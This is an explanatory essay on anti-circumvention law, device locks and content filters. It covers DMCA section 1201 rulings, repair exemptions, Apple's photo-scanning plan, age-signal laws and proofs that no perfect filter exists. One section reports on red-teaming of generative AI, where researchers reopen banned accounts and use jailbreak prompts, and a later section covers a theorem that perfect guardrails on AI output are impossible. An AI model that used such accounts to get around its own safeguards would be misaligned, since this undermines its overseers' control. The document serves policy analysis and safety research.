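Manufacturers soon invoked section 1201 to protect products that had little to do with piracy. Chamberlain made garage-door openers whose remote controls sent a different code each time, so a thief could not record and replay the signal. Skylink sold a universal remote that opened the same doors without using the changing codes. Chamberlain argued that Skylink's remote circumvented a lock on the copyrighted software in its openers.

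An appeal court ruled for Skylink in August 2004. It held that the law applies only where circumvention has a reasonable connection to copyright infringement, and homeowners do not infringe copyright by opening their own garages. The court reasoned that without this limit, any manufacturer could put a little copyrighted text behind trivial encryption and use the law to block competing accessories.

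Lexmark sold some printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to return the empties only to Lexmark. A chip in each cartridge identified itself to the printer, which would not work with a refilled cartridge. Static Control Components sold refillers a chip that imitated Lexmark's. Lexmark obtained a court order against the chip in early 2003, but an appeal court overturned it in October 2004. The judges compared Lexmark's chip to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. It did not control access to the printer's software, they reasoned, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software straight from its memory.

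These rulings made it much harder to use section 1201 to protect a market in parts or accessories. But Static Control was under the court order for well over a year before it won. In a 2010 case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, another appeal court rejected the requirement that circumvention be connected to copyright infringement. The reach of the law therefore still depends partly on which court hears the case.

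Companies are still testing how far section 1201 reaches. Google sued under it to stop SerpApi, which extracts Google's search results and supplies them to other companies. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a judge had dismissed the suit, though Google could file it again.

### Exemptions every three years

Congress expected that the ban on access might block lawful uses, so it created a procedure for temporary exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides on them, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to hamper lawful uses during the next three years. The Federal Register (2024) sets out the results of the ninth round, including these:

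| What people wanted to do | Decision in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Use short film clips in university teaching | renewed |
| Install other software on phones, smart TVs and routers | renewed |
| Repair food equipment in shops and restaurants | granted |
| Read the operating data of their own vehicles | granted |
| Repair commercial and industrial equipment in general | refused, as too varied a group |
| Let researchers use a library's preserved video games from elsewhere | refused, partly because of the risk to sales of old games |
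| Test generative AI systems for harmful output | refused, because section 1201 was not the obstacle |

The exemption for food equipment grew out of problems with soft-serve ice cream machines, which broke down often and displayed error codes that owners could not interpret. Another exemption, which let disabled players use alternative controllers, lapsed because nobody asked to renew it, although the Register had thought it so well justified that she urged Congress to make it permanent.

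The exemptions also cover only the act of circumvention. A restaurant may get around the lock on its ice cream machine, but few restaurants can write a program for doing so, and a company that sells them one can still break the ban on tools.

Two researchers challenged section 1201's bans and exemption procedure in court in 2016. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, was writing a book on security research. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, who had extracted the first Xbox's key, wanted to sell a device for saving and editing video protected by HDCP. They argued that the law restricted too much speech and that its exemptions amounted to a system of licences to speak. The government conceded that Green could publish his book, but the courts refused to protect Huang's device while the case continued. In *Green v. Department of Justice*, decided in August 2024, an appeal court rejected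 the remaining challenge to the law as a whole. The bans and the exemption procedure remain in force, though people can still argue that a particular use of the law violates their rights.

### The request from AI researchers

The refusal on AI was more favourable to researchers than it sounds. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, wanted legal protection for people who test generative AI systems for bias and other harmful output. These testers may need to get around account bans, limits on how fast they can send requests, and safeguards that block some answers.

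The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that none of the methods described was likely to count as circumvention. A banned researcher who opens a new account logs in with a valid password. A rate limit restricts how much people use a system but doesn't require a key. The safeguards let through a nearly infinite variety of requests, and the system processes a cleverly worded one, known as a jailbreak, like any other. The Register found that the real obstacle was the companies' power to close accounts, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change.

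Unlike CSS, an AI model's safeguards have no key. If courts follow the Register, AI companies will find it hard to use section 1201 against people who get around safeguards with words alone. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers can cite this reasoning if a company threatens them, but still have no guaranteed protection. Breaking encryption for research other than security work probably remains illegal, and computer-misuse law may also apply.

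### The current round

In the tenth round, now under way, the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions until October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Weinberg's *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)* reports that nobody opposed renewing the exemption for using other companies' materials in 3D printers. New requests include an exemption for removing software that tracks what people watch on smart TVs. Van der Sar's *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* describes another request, from disc owners who want to make replacement copies because they lost their digital versions when a streaming service closed.

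The exception is the repair of medical devices. Two manufacturers' associations sued over this exemption, but an appeal court upheld it on 1 September 2026. According to LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), the judges accepted that independent technicians use the software to get a broken machine working and do not compete with the software's owners.

Eight weeks later the Copyright Office decided that the exemption needed a full review. One of the associations had submitted new evidence that manufacturers license servicing software separately from the machine, so breaking the software's lock might harm a real market. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, quotes the repair company Trimedx on the alternative to breaking the lock, which in one case meant choosing between the manufacturer's "inflated costs" and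 leaving a device out of use. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and the last on 22 March 2027.

### Laws that tell manufacturers what to build

Section 1201 punishes people for breaking a lock, but with minor exceptions it does not require manufacturers to install one. In March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings introduced a bill that would have required one. It would have given manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups a year to agree on a standard for copy protection. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, would have written one. After that, nobody could have sold a "digital media device" without it, and the definition was broad enough to cover PCs and much of their software. Disney supported the bill, technology companies opposed it, and it died in committee.

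The FCC then tried a mandate for televisions alone. American stations broadcast unencrypted, so anyone could build a receiver that recorded a programme and put it online. In November 2003 the FCC approved the broadcast flag, a marker in the signal that would trigger copying restrictions in receivers. Receivers made from July 2005 would have had to apply those restrictions and resist alteration by their owners. The requirement to resist alteration threatened home-built recorders running open-source software, because their owners can change any part of that software.

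Library associations and consumer groups sued, and in May 2005 an appeal court struck the rule down. It held that the FCC could regulate how a device receives a broadcast but not what the device does with the programme afterwards. Viacom, which owned CBS, had warned that the network would stop broadcasting in high definition without a flag, but CBS continued its high-definition broadcasts without one.

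Ten years later, the FCC caused a much broader lock than it had asked for. Wi-Fi routers that transmit on the wrong channels can interfere with weather radar at airports. Under rules that took effect for new models in June 2015, manufacturers had to prevent owners from setting the radio's frequency or power outside the approved limits. Doctorow had described roughly this case in 2011. In its guidance, the FCC asked manufacturers how they would keep out DD-WRT, a popular free replacement for router firmware. After protests, the FCC said it had not meant to ban such firmware, and it rewrote the guidance in November.

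By early 2016 the router maker TP-Link was nevertheless blocking all replacement firmware on new routers for the American market. Owners install such firmware to add features or to keep getting security fixes after the manufacturer stops supplying them, and neither purpose has anything to do with radar. In August 2016 TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle a separate complaint that a country setting on some of its routers let owners exceed American power limits. It also agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers on a way to allow other firmware. A narrower lock was possible, and a competitor, Linksys, had already promised to keep one range of routers open by storing the radio limits separately.

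TP-Link's decision made commercial sense. A single signature check on the whole firmware is cheap and easy to explain to a regulator, whereas protecting only the radio settings takes extra engineering for each chip. The manufacturer may also be fined if a narrow lock fails, while owners are affected most if a broad lock keeps out harmless software. The broadcast flag had the same problem, since the simplest way to make a receiver comply with it is to stop the owner from changing anything. A regulator that wants a narrow lock therefore has to require manufacturers to leave the rest of the device open, which the FCC did only in the settlement.

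### Whom the bans stop

The ban on tools works against people and companies that a court can find. 321 Studios sold popular programs for copying DVDs until courts ordered it to stop in 2004, and it closed that summer. Gary Bowser, who helped sell devices for playing copied games on Nintendo consoles, was sentenced in 2022 to more than three years in prison. Like the CSS contract, the law keeps polished products out of shops, but it also binds people who never signed a contract. It works less well against a free download by an unknown author, as Denuvo's owner found in its 2026 lawsuit. People who can't use or don't trust such a download may give up, so the ban probably reduces casual copying, though nobody has measured by how much.

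The harm is also hard to measure, because a researcher who drops a project or a company that never builds a compatible part leaves little evidence. The Hacking Policy Council (2024) cited the large number of signatures on a letter asking for protection as evidence that the law was likely to deter AI research. The Register wanted evidence that section 1201 itself had stopped researchers. She noted that one researcher had been banned twice from the image generator Midjourney, opened two more accounts and finished the work. Her objection to the AI request is fair, but Felten's withdrawn paper and the delay over XCP show that the law can deter research.

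The exemptions reduce these burdens for people who know about them and can do the work themselves. Reid argues in *The Future of Copyright Rulemaking* that the Copyright Office is too exacting. In 2024 the Register recommended refusing requests on AI research, industrial repair and preserved games, although NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, had supported them. The Librarian accepted all the Register's recommendations but urged Congress to deal with AI research and repair directly, because a copyright procedure is poorly suited to either.

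Canada has changed its law permanently instead of relying on temporary exemptions. Since November 2024 Canadians have been allowed to circumvent locks to diagnose, maintain or repair a product. A companion law lets them do so to make products work together, so a manufacturer can study a tractor's software to build a compatible attachment. But repairers still may not hire a circumvention specialist, so Petit (2024), in *Bill C-244*, expects only a limited effect on the repair market. Doctorow has urged Canada to legalise circumvention tools too, but the country's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico requires it to keep its ban on them.

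Under a European Union directive that member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, makers of certain products, including phones and washing machines, may not use hardware or software to obstruct repair without a legitimate reason. Protecting intellectual property counts as a legitimate reason, and the EU's 2001 ban on circumvention remains in force.

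## Content filters installed on computers and phones

Since the 1990s governments have asked for filters on computers and phones that block pornography or pictures of child abuse, usually to protect children. This material carries no marker like the broadcast flag, so the filters have to identify it by other means.

### How a filter recognises forbidden content

The simplest filters use lists. Before the browser opens a page, the filter checks the address against a list of forbidden sites. This rarely fails for a listed site, but somebody has to find each site first, and sites change addresses. Other filters search for forbidden words, which also works on new pages but ignores what the words mean. In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because its filter found an obscene word inside the town's name.

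Stricter filter settings can block many more health sites while blocking only slightly more pornography. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) tested several American products. At the least restrictive settings, the filters blocked 87 percent of pornographic sites and 1.4 percent of health sites. At the strictest settings, they blocked 91 percent of pornographic sites and 24 percent of health sites, about seventeen times as many health sites as before.

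A perceptual hash is a short code used to recognise copies of a particular image. Unlike an ordinary hash, it stays almost the same when the image changes slightly. A toy version divides a photo into nine squares, measures the brightness of each, and writes 1 for every square brighter than the photo's average and 0 for every other square.

| Version of the photo | Brightness of the nine squares | Average | Hash |
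|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 180, 40, 190, 60, 30, 50, 40, 20 | 90 | 110100000 |
| Slightly brighter | 210, 190, 50, 200, 70, 40, 60, 50, 30 | 100 | 110100000 |
| White logo in the last corner | 200, 180, 40, 190, 60, 30, 50, 40, 200 | 110 | 110100001 |

A filter that tolerates a difference of one digit will match all three versions. It will also match any unrelated photo that is bright in the same places, since nine digits allow only 512 different hashes. Real perceptual hashes are much longer, so accidental matches are rare, but they still become more common as the tolerance increases.

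Since 2009 many online services have used PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash from Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid, to find known pictures of child abuse. Bodies such as America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation maintain the lists of hashes. The method can't find a picture that nobody has reported yet.

A trained classifier can block images that are not on a list of known forbidden images. Developers train it on many images that people have labelled as forbidden or permitted, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. It then gives each new image a score and blocks those above a cut-off. A classifier makes many more mistakes than matching against a list does, and the effect of those mistakes depends on how rare the forbidden material is.

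Suppose a filter examines a million images, of which one in a thousand is forbidden. It catches 99 percent of the forbidden images and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the permitted ones (its false-positive rate).

- Of the 1,000 forbidden images, it blocks 990 and misses 10.
- Of the 999,000 permitted images, it blocks 9,990.

The filter classifies about 99 percent of all images correctly, but ten out of every eleven images it blocks should have been allowed. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent before half the blocks were correct. This limit follows from arithmetic, and theorems about programs set further limits on some filters.

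The harm caused by a filter's error depends on how the company and the police respond. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

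### Early mandates

Since the early 2000s, American law has required schools and libraries that accept certain federal subsidies to use filters. The Supreme Court upheld the rule for libraries in 2003, partly because adults can ask a librarian to switch the filter off. Australia and China tried to get filters onto home computers.

In August 2007 the Australian government began offering families free filters under a programme called NetAlert, at a cost of A$84 million. Within days Tom Wood, a 16-year-old from Melbourne, got around one of them in about half an hour. He left its icon on the screen so parents would think it was still working. The government added another filter, and Wood got around that one too. He said it was more urgent to tackle cyberbullying and teach children to protect their privacy.

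An average ten-year-old might not have been able to do what one clever teenager did, although the teenager could have told his friends how. The larger failure was that few families wanted the filters. A new government reported in early 2008 that people had downloaded or ordered about 144,000 copies and were still using roughly 29,000, against a target of 1.4 million households. The government closed the scheme at the end of 2008.

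In May 2009 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ordered manufacturers to supply a filter called Green Dam Youth Escort with every PC sold from 1 July. That June, Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, researchers at the University of Michigan, published *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, which describes how the filter worked and what they found in about a day of testing.

Green Dam combined lists of addresses and words with an image classifier that looked for large areas of skin colour but made an exception for close-ups of faces. Chinese users reported that it blocked pictures of Garfield, the orange cartoon cat, and missed nude pictures of people with dark skin. The word filter also monitored what people typed and closed the program they were typing in if it found a forbidden phrase. Its lists included obscene phrases and political ones, many of the latter about the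 banned Falun Gong movement.

Wolchok and colleagues also found that the filter made PCs less safe. Green Dam copied each web address into a fixed amount of memory, and a longer address overflowed into memory that controlled what the processor ran next. Any website a user visited could therefore take control of the PC. A flaw in the blacklist updates gave the maker, or anyone impersonating it, another way to take control. After the maker issued a patch, the researchers soon found that a website could still take over the PC.

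Several of the blacklists came from CyberSitter, an American filter. Whoever copied them left in a CyberSitter news bulletin from 2004. CyberSitter's owner later sued for $2.2 billion.

American trade officials, PC makers and Chinese internet users objected to the order. The ministry postponed it hours before the deadline, and in August the minister said that only schools, internet cafés and other public places would have to install Green Dam. It isn't clear which objection mattered most. The objection about security flaws was probably the hardest to answer, because the order would have put them on nearly every new PC in the country.

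### Do household filters protect children?

Even a filter that works as designed may do little to protect children. Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute tested this in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018). They first used a European survey of 9,352 boys and 9,357 girls. Interviewers had asked parents or other caregivers whether they used a filter, and the adolescents whether they had seen sexual material online.

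Filters explained less than half a percent of the variation in what adolescents had seen. Przybylski and Nash also estimated that 17 to 77 households would have to use a filter to keep one young person from seeing such material. By those estimates, a filter lowers a child's risk by between just over one percentage point (1/77) and about six (1/17).

They then published their planned analysis, so that they could not choose a flattering one later, and interviewed about a thousand British adolescents and their caregivers. This time they found no significant protection from filters.

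These studies compare families that chose a filter with families that did not. Some parents may install one because their child has already seen something upsetting, which would hide a real benefit. Przybylski and Nash asked for randomised trials for this reason. Children also use friends' phones, which a filter on the family's computer doesn't cover. The results are good evidence that home filters made little difference in practice, but they can't show what a filter on every child's phone would do.

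### Apple's plan to search photos

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would search for known pictures of child abuse. It planned to search only photos that the owner was uploading to iCloud, its storage service. Other companies already searched photos on their own servers. Apple wanted the phone to compare photos with the known pictures, so that the company would learn nothing about photos that did not match.

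The system would have worked like this:

1. The phone calculates a perceptual hash of the photo with a program called NeuralHash.
2. It compares this with an encrypted list of hashes that came from NCMEC and at least one child-protection body in another country. The encryption keeps the phone and its owner from learning the result.
3. It uploads the photo with an encrypted "voucher" that records the result.
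4. Once an account has 30 matches, Apple can open the vouchers for those photos. It checks them with another perceptual hash, and an employee looks at low-quality copies. If they do show abuse, Apple closes the account and tells NCMEC.

Mathematics, and not only Apple's promise, would have kept the company from opening any voucher before there were 30 matches. Suppose two matches are enough and the key is 7. The phone picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and puts a different point from that line in each matching voucher. Somebody with only the point (1, 10) could draw any number of lines through it, so the key could be anything. Only one line passes through both (1, 10) and (2, 13), and it crosses the axis at 7. A threshold of 30 needs a more complicated curve, which takes at least 30 points to determine.

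The threshold also reduced the risk of flagging an account because of false matches. Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the list and got three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million instead, and claimed that its chance of wrongly flagging a given account in a year was below one in a trillion. A rough calculation supports this. Someone with a million photos would expect one false match, and the chance of getting 30 is about one in 10^33 if false matches are independent. But they may not be, since people take many near-identical shots of the same scene. The calculation also assumes that nobody produces false matches on purpose.

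Within two weeks, a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found NeuralHash in an earlier version of the iPhone's software and published a way to extract it. Hours later the researcher Cory Cornelius posted a grey pattern with the same hash as a photo of a dog. A malicious person could in principle send a victim 30 harmless-looking pictures that matched the list, but they would need the hashes of listed images and would still have to get the pictures past Apple's other hash and its employees. Apple replied that the published version was not the final one.

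Evasion was a bigger problem for the plan's purpose. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek et al., 2022) showed that changes too small for most people to notice could give a picture a different NeuralHash. An offender could also simply turn off iCloud Photos.

In October 2021, fourteen security researchers, including Ross Anderson and Bruce Schneier, published the broadest criticism, *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). It argues that scanning on the device neither prevents crime reliably nor avoids surveillance. People who want to evade the scanner can study the copy on their own devices. Owners can't check what a secret list contains, and a government could demand that it include political images. Once phones have the software, only a policy limits it to photos being uploaded to iCloud, and extending it to everything else on the phone would take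 little work.

Apple answered that it would refuse such demands, and that requiring bodies in two countries to supply each hash would stop one government from adding its own. These safeguards would protect users well while Apple kept to them, but a law could overrule Apple. In July 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical experts at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* that engineers could make scanning on phones safe in many situations. They thought critics should examine particular designs instead of rejecting the whole idea.

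Child-protection groups had welcomed the plan. They pointed out that victims suffer again when pictures of their abuse circulate, which can go on for decades. They also noted that Apple found little by other means. In 2023 it sent 267 reports to NCMEC, while Google sent about 1.5 million and Meta more than 30 million. Those totals include duplicates and cover different kinds of services, but they suggest that many offenders don't take even simple precautions, so a filter that experts can evade might still catch many of them.

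Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later said that scanning everyone's stored photos would give thieves new ways to reach the data and could lead to demands for wider searches. In December 2024 victims of abuse sued Apple for dropping the plan. Apple kept Communication Safety, a classifier that detects nudity in pictures that children send or receive. It warns the child and blurs the picture without reporting anything to Apple.

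### The European proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order online services to search for child abuse. Orders could cover known pictures, new pictures and attempts by adults to groom children. They could also apply to services with end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages secret from the company that carries them. Such a service could comply only by having the user's phone examine messages before encrypting them.

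The European Parliament wanted to leave encrypted messages out of scanning. National governments disagreed until November 2025, when they settled on a version without compulsory scanning that would let companies keep scanning voluntarily. Companies had been doing so under a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules, due to expire in April 2026. The Parliament rejected a child-abuse scanning bill in March 2026 and revived it in July, according to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images*.

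Voluntary scanning already gives police many reports to review. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Its officers had to review them all, and judged that nearly half involved nothing criminal under German law. Not all of these were filter errors, because the law differs between countries and some reports come from users.

### Britain's ultimatum

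Most of the pictures that now concern the British government are new. The Internet Watch Foundation found that 91 percent of the abuse reports it assessed in 2024 included images that children had taken of themselves, often because somebody had tricked or coerced them. A list of known hashes cannot identify a new picture, so stopping a child from taking or sending one requires a classifier on the device.

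On 8 June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to block nudity on the phones and tablets that children use. Otherwise, the government would legislate, with fines and, as a last resort, criminal liability for executives. Malwarebytes' *Children's phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026) reports that Apple's Communication Safety already covered Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime and some other apps, and that Google blurred images, but not videos, in its own Messages app. The government complained that these protections did not cover the camera, search functions or other companies' messaging apps.

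The deadline passed on 8 September. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the culture secretary told Parliament that Apple and Google had made "significant commitments" but that these did not match the scale of the problem. She committed the government to a law requiring protection on devices, and said it would reconsider if the companies acted first. She gave no date for a bill. The government also wants apps that children use to stop them viewing or sharing nudity.

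The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws as government prepares* sets out the principles:

- Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send a nude image with any feature of the device, including the camera and other companies' apps.
- The filter must be on by default, so that parents do not have to do anything.
- Only an adult who has proved their age should be able to get past it.

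According to the UK government, a service that helps children to remove their images received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. The service was new in 2021, so some of the increase may be because more children had heard of it. Chris Sherwood, chief executive of the children's charity NSPCC, told Bloomberg that children could not face more delays.

Unlike Apple's plan, this one would have the phone block a matching picture, with no need to tell a company or the police. After an error, the owner would usually lose a photo rather than lose an account or be visited by detectives. Errors could still be frequent. At the 1 percent rate in the earlier example, a family that takes a thousand ordinary photos a year would lose ten of them. The Next Web reports that Apple and Google have raised the problem of holiday photos and pictures for a doctor.

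Adults could avoid these mistakes by proving their age, but that raises privacy concerns. The government wants the companies to do all this without collecting any data. Malwarebytes doubts that they can, since executives who face prosecution will want records of what the system did. The government's example of a working product is SafeToNet's HarmBlock, which analyses images on the phone. Its source code is not public, which makes it harder for outsiders to check.

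A filter on a modern phone should be harder to remove than NetAlert was. Tom Wood was using a PC that ran any software he chose, whereas an iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed. The campaign group Big Brother Watch has pointed out that children are more likely to get around the British filter by using an older device or an adult's. The filter would therefore work best on a child who is not trying to get around it, such as one whom an adult is pressuring to send a picture. An adult with that much influence may also tell the child which device to use.

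Critics still object, as they did in 2021, that the software could later be put to other uses. The messaging service Signal warned that a government could make it "detect nudity today and political speech tomorrow". Green Dam's word lists show that a filter can target political speech, although they included political phrases from the start. Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher at King's College London, called scanning on the device "the least evil approach" but said it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages.

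### Age signals

Three American states have chosen a measure that involves no scanning. The operating system prompts for the age of the device's main user and passes an age range to apps. This signal doesn't block anything itself, but apps that receive it have to apply whatever rules protect children of that age.

California passed its Digital Age Assurance Act in 2025 and amended it with a bill that the governor signed on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the amended text. When somebody sets up an account on a new device, the system must ask for the main user's age or birth date. When somebody downloads and opens an app, its developer must request a signal that gives the user's age range: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or 18 and over. The developer is then legally presumed to know that range and can't plead ignorance if it breaks a law on children's data.

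Colorado's governor signed a very similar law in June, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Age Attestation on Computing Devices* (2026). Illinois followed on 31 July, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026). The Illinois law also requires apps to use certain default settings for minors. These include blocking messages from unknown adults and silencing notifications between 10 pm and 7 am, according to Rudra's *Illinois Just Told Every Operating System to Start Reporting Your Kid's Age* (2026). Parents and older teenagers can change these settings.

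| | California | Colorado | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems must ask for age from | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $7,500 per affected child | $7,500 per affected child | $50,000 per violation |
| Exemption for open-source systems | yes | yes, if users can install modified versions | no |

None of the three laws requires proof of age at setup. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) that asking users for a birth date "provides no real verification". The state hopes that parents will set up their children's devices and answer truthfully, but a teenager who sets up their own phone can claim to be 18.

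The signal resembles remote attestation with the Owner Override that Seth Schoen proposed, because the person who sets up the device decides what it reports. The signal is therefore easy to falsify, but the system needs no identity documents. It will probably work for young children with attentive parents and fail for many determined teenagers.

EFF objects that one age per device doesn't allow for the many families who share devices. It also expects that developers who learn a user is a minor will block the user to avoid liability, even from material that minors have a right to see. The law does not require verification, but EFF argues that the threat of penalties will push companies towards it. California reduced that threat by protecting developers from liability for a false signal if they make a good-faith effort.

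### The exemption for systems that users can change

The Californian and Colorado proposals at first covered every operating system, including the many versions of Linux that volunteers write and give away. EFF (2026) told California's legislature in May that most of these have no central accounts, so nobody can ask users their age. Volunteers also have no lawyers and could not pay the penalties. One project, MidnightBSD, had responded by barring Californians from using it. In *Your phone or computer may soon ask how old you are*, Bradbury (2026) reports that the makers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, said they would not comply and would give up sales in some regions if necessary.

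Both states then added exemptions. California exempted anyone who distributes a system under "license terms that permit a recipient to copy, redistribute, and modify the software". That covers the main open-source licences, and so Linux in its usual forms. Its legislature also dropped a plan to extend the signals to browsers and websites. EFF then withdrew its opposition to the amending bill in July, though it still objects to the underlying law (EFF, 2026).

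EFF's main arguments were about cost and the lack of accounts. But the exemption also reflects a point that Doctorow made in 2011. Anyone allowed to change an operating system can delete the age question, or make the system always answer "18 and over", and then share the altered version. Requiring the question would have burdened the volunteers without stopping anyone who wanted to avoid it. California's rule can be effective only where the maker, not the user, controls the software.

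The gap is small for now because few children use Linux at home. It could grow if teenagers learn that a free operating system sends no signal, though most phones have a locked start-up process that prevents them from installing one.

California's wording raises a harder problem with those locked phones, because a company can publish its software under an open licence and still sell a device that blocks modified versions from starting. Much of Android is available under such a licence, but many Android phones won't run an altered copy. EFF noted that it was unclear how the exemption would apply when a commercial product contains an open-source system.

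The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-051* exempts a provider from providing the signal only if it places no technical or contractual restrictions on installing modified versions. A company that publishes its code but locks the device still has to provide the signal. The exemption gives manufacturers a modest reason to leave devices open, whereas the American rules on Wi-Fi routers gave TP-Link a reason to lock everything. Rudra reports that Carl Richell, the founder of the Linux computer maker System76, worked on the exemption with the state's lawmakers.

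Illinois has no exemption for volunteers. Its law applies to any "covered manufacturer", which the Illinois General Assembly defines to include operating system providers. It isn't clear how the state would collect a penalty from a project whose contributors live in many countries.

The exemptions may also harm the people they are meant to help. Holwerda (2026), in *Age verification exemptions for open source operating systems feel like Phyrric victories*, predicts that developers afraid of liability will refuse to let their apps run on systems that send no age signal. Users would then go back to Windows, for which Microsoft has announced a way to pass ages to apps. Schoen had the same worry about attestation.

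California's law does not require apps to turn such systems away, and it does not tell developers what to do when no signal arrives. A cautious company could ask users their age itself or exclude them. Holwerda's prediction has not been tested yet, because California's law, the earliest of the three, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

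## What can be proved about perfect filters

A better image classifier might have kept Green Dam from blocking pictures of Garfield. But for some tasks, mathematicians can prove that every filter will make mistakes, however well designed. The clearest example is judging a program by what it would do.

### A search that may never end

Here is a short program:

1. Set n to 1.
2. Add up all the divisors of n that are smaller than n.
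3. If the total equals n, go to step 4. Otherwise add 2 to n and go back to step 2.
4. Delete every file on the computer.

Some even numbers pass the test in step 3, such as 6, because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. But this program tries only odd numbers. If an odd number with the same property exists, the program will eventually delete everything. If none exists, it will run forever and delete nothing. To classify the program correctly, a filter would have to determine whether such a number exists, a question mathematicians have worked on for centuries.

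One hard case doesn't rule out a perfect filter, since somebody might solve it and build the answer into the filter. The general proof goes back to Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Somebody could then write a program C that runs H on C's own text, then runs for ever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". H is wrong about C either way, so H cannot exist.

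In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, the computer scientist David Evans uses this result to rule out a perfect virus detector. He modifies an arbitrary program P so that it writes only to a temporary copy of the computer's files, which disappears afterwards. P can no longer infect anything, but it still stops or runs for ever as before. He then adds a virus that starts when P finishes. The combined program infects files if and only if P stops, so a perfect detector would solve the halting problem.

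Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it and others lack it, no method can correctly classify every program. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or properties with a time limit. For example, a filter can check whether a program deletes a file in its first thousand steps by running it for that many steps on a spare machine.

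### Cohen's contradictory virus

Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gave a more direct proof for viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs. Suppose a detector D identifies every virus without error. Cohen's "contradictory virus" runs D on its own text. If D reports a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D reports no virus, the program infects other programs, so it is one. D is wrong in both cases, so no such detector can exist.

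The detector's maker could add this program to a list of known viruses. But that would create a new detector, and a program that runs the new detector on itself would defeat it in the same way.

Cohen also pointed out that for any particular virus, there is a scheme that can detect it. The virus in his example put the number 1234567 in the first line of every infected program, so a scanner could look for that line. The virus writer could respond by changing the number to 123456. Antivirus companies can therefore sell products that are useful but never perfect. According to Evans, they balance the viruses they miss against false alarms that annoy customers.

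### Filters for a model that can write anything

AI language models can write programs as well as ordinary text. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out when a filter on such a model's output can be perfect. They use these definitions, in slightly different words:

- A generator takes a prompt and some random digits and produces a text. It is "full" if it can produce every finite text.
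- A policy is a set of forbidden texts.
- A filter is a program that reads the prompt and the output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it.
- A policy is decidable if some program can always work out, in a finite time, whether a text is forbidden.

A filter is perfect if it stops all forbidden texts and lets all permitted ones through. The main theorem is that a full generator can have a perfect filter if and only if the policy is decidable.

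Half of the proof is immediate, because a program that can always work out whether a text is forbidden can serve as the filter.

For the other half, suppose somebody has a perfect filter and wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden. The filter takes a prompt as well as a text, so they run the generator on each combination of prompt and random digits in turn until it produces the text. This search always ends, because the generator can produce every text. They then give the filter that prompt and the text. The filter blocks the text exactly when it is forbidden, so this procedure decides the policy.

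No filter can perfectly enforce an undecidable policy, such as one that forbids every program that would ever delete a user's files. A filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts. If it wrongly blocked only a finite number, even three million, a company could put those texts on a list and always let them through. The filter would then be perfect, which is impossible. Similarly, a filter that passes everything permitted must also pass infinitely many forbidden texts.

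The theorem also applies to a filter that is itself an AI model. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, any filter that makes random choices is still wrong at least half the time on some output.

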